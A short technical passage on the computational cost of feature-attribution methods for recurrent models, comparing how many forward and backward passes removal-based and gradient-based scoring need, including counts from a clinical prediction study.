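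A single bidirectional layer also saves about half the computation, because the forward direction can reuse the states before the replaced input and the backward direction can reuse those after it. The saving is smaller with a second bidirectional layer, which has to run in full because every position in the first layer's output contains a changed state from at least one direction.

Reusing states saves little computation when coalitions are random. If each input has a 50% chance of being removed, the first missing input is usually one of the first two, so only about one step can be reused on average. Coalitions that keep a long run of early inputs save more, but favoring them biases the sample unless the analyst corrects the weights.

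The comparison changes again when a model makes a prediction at every step, as in the clinical study. One backward pass scores every input for one prediction, while one forward pass with an input removed shows that input's effect on every later prediction. Scoring all 465,696 feature-time pairs for a single prediction takes one backward pass or 465,696 extra forward passes. For all 2,016 predictions, it takes 2,016 backward passes or the same 465,696 forward passes, so the ratio of forward to backward passes falls from 465,696 to 231, the number of features.
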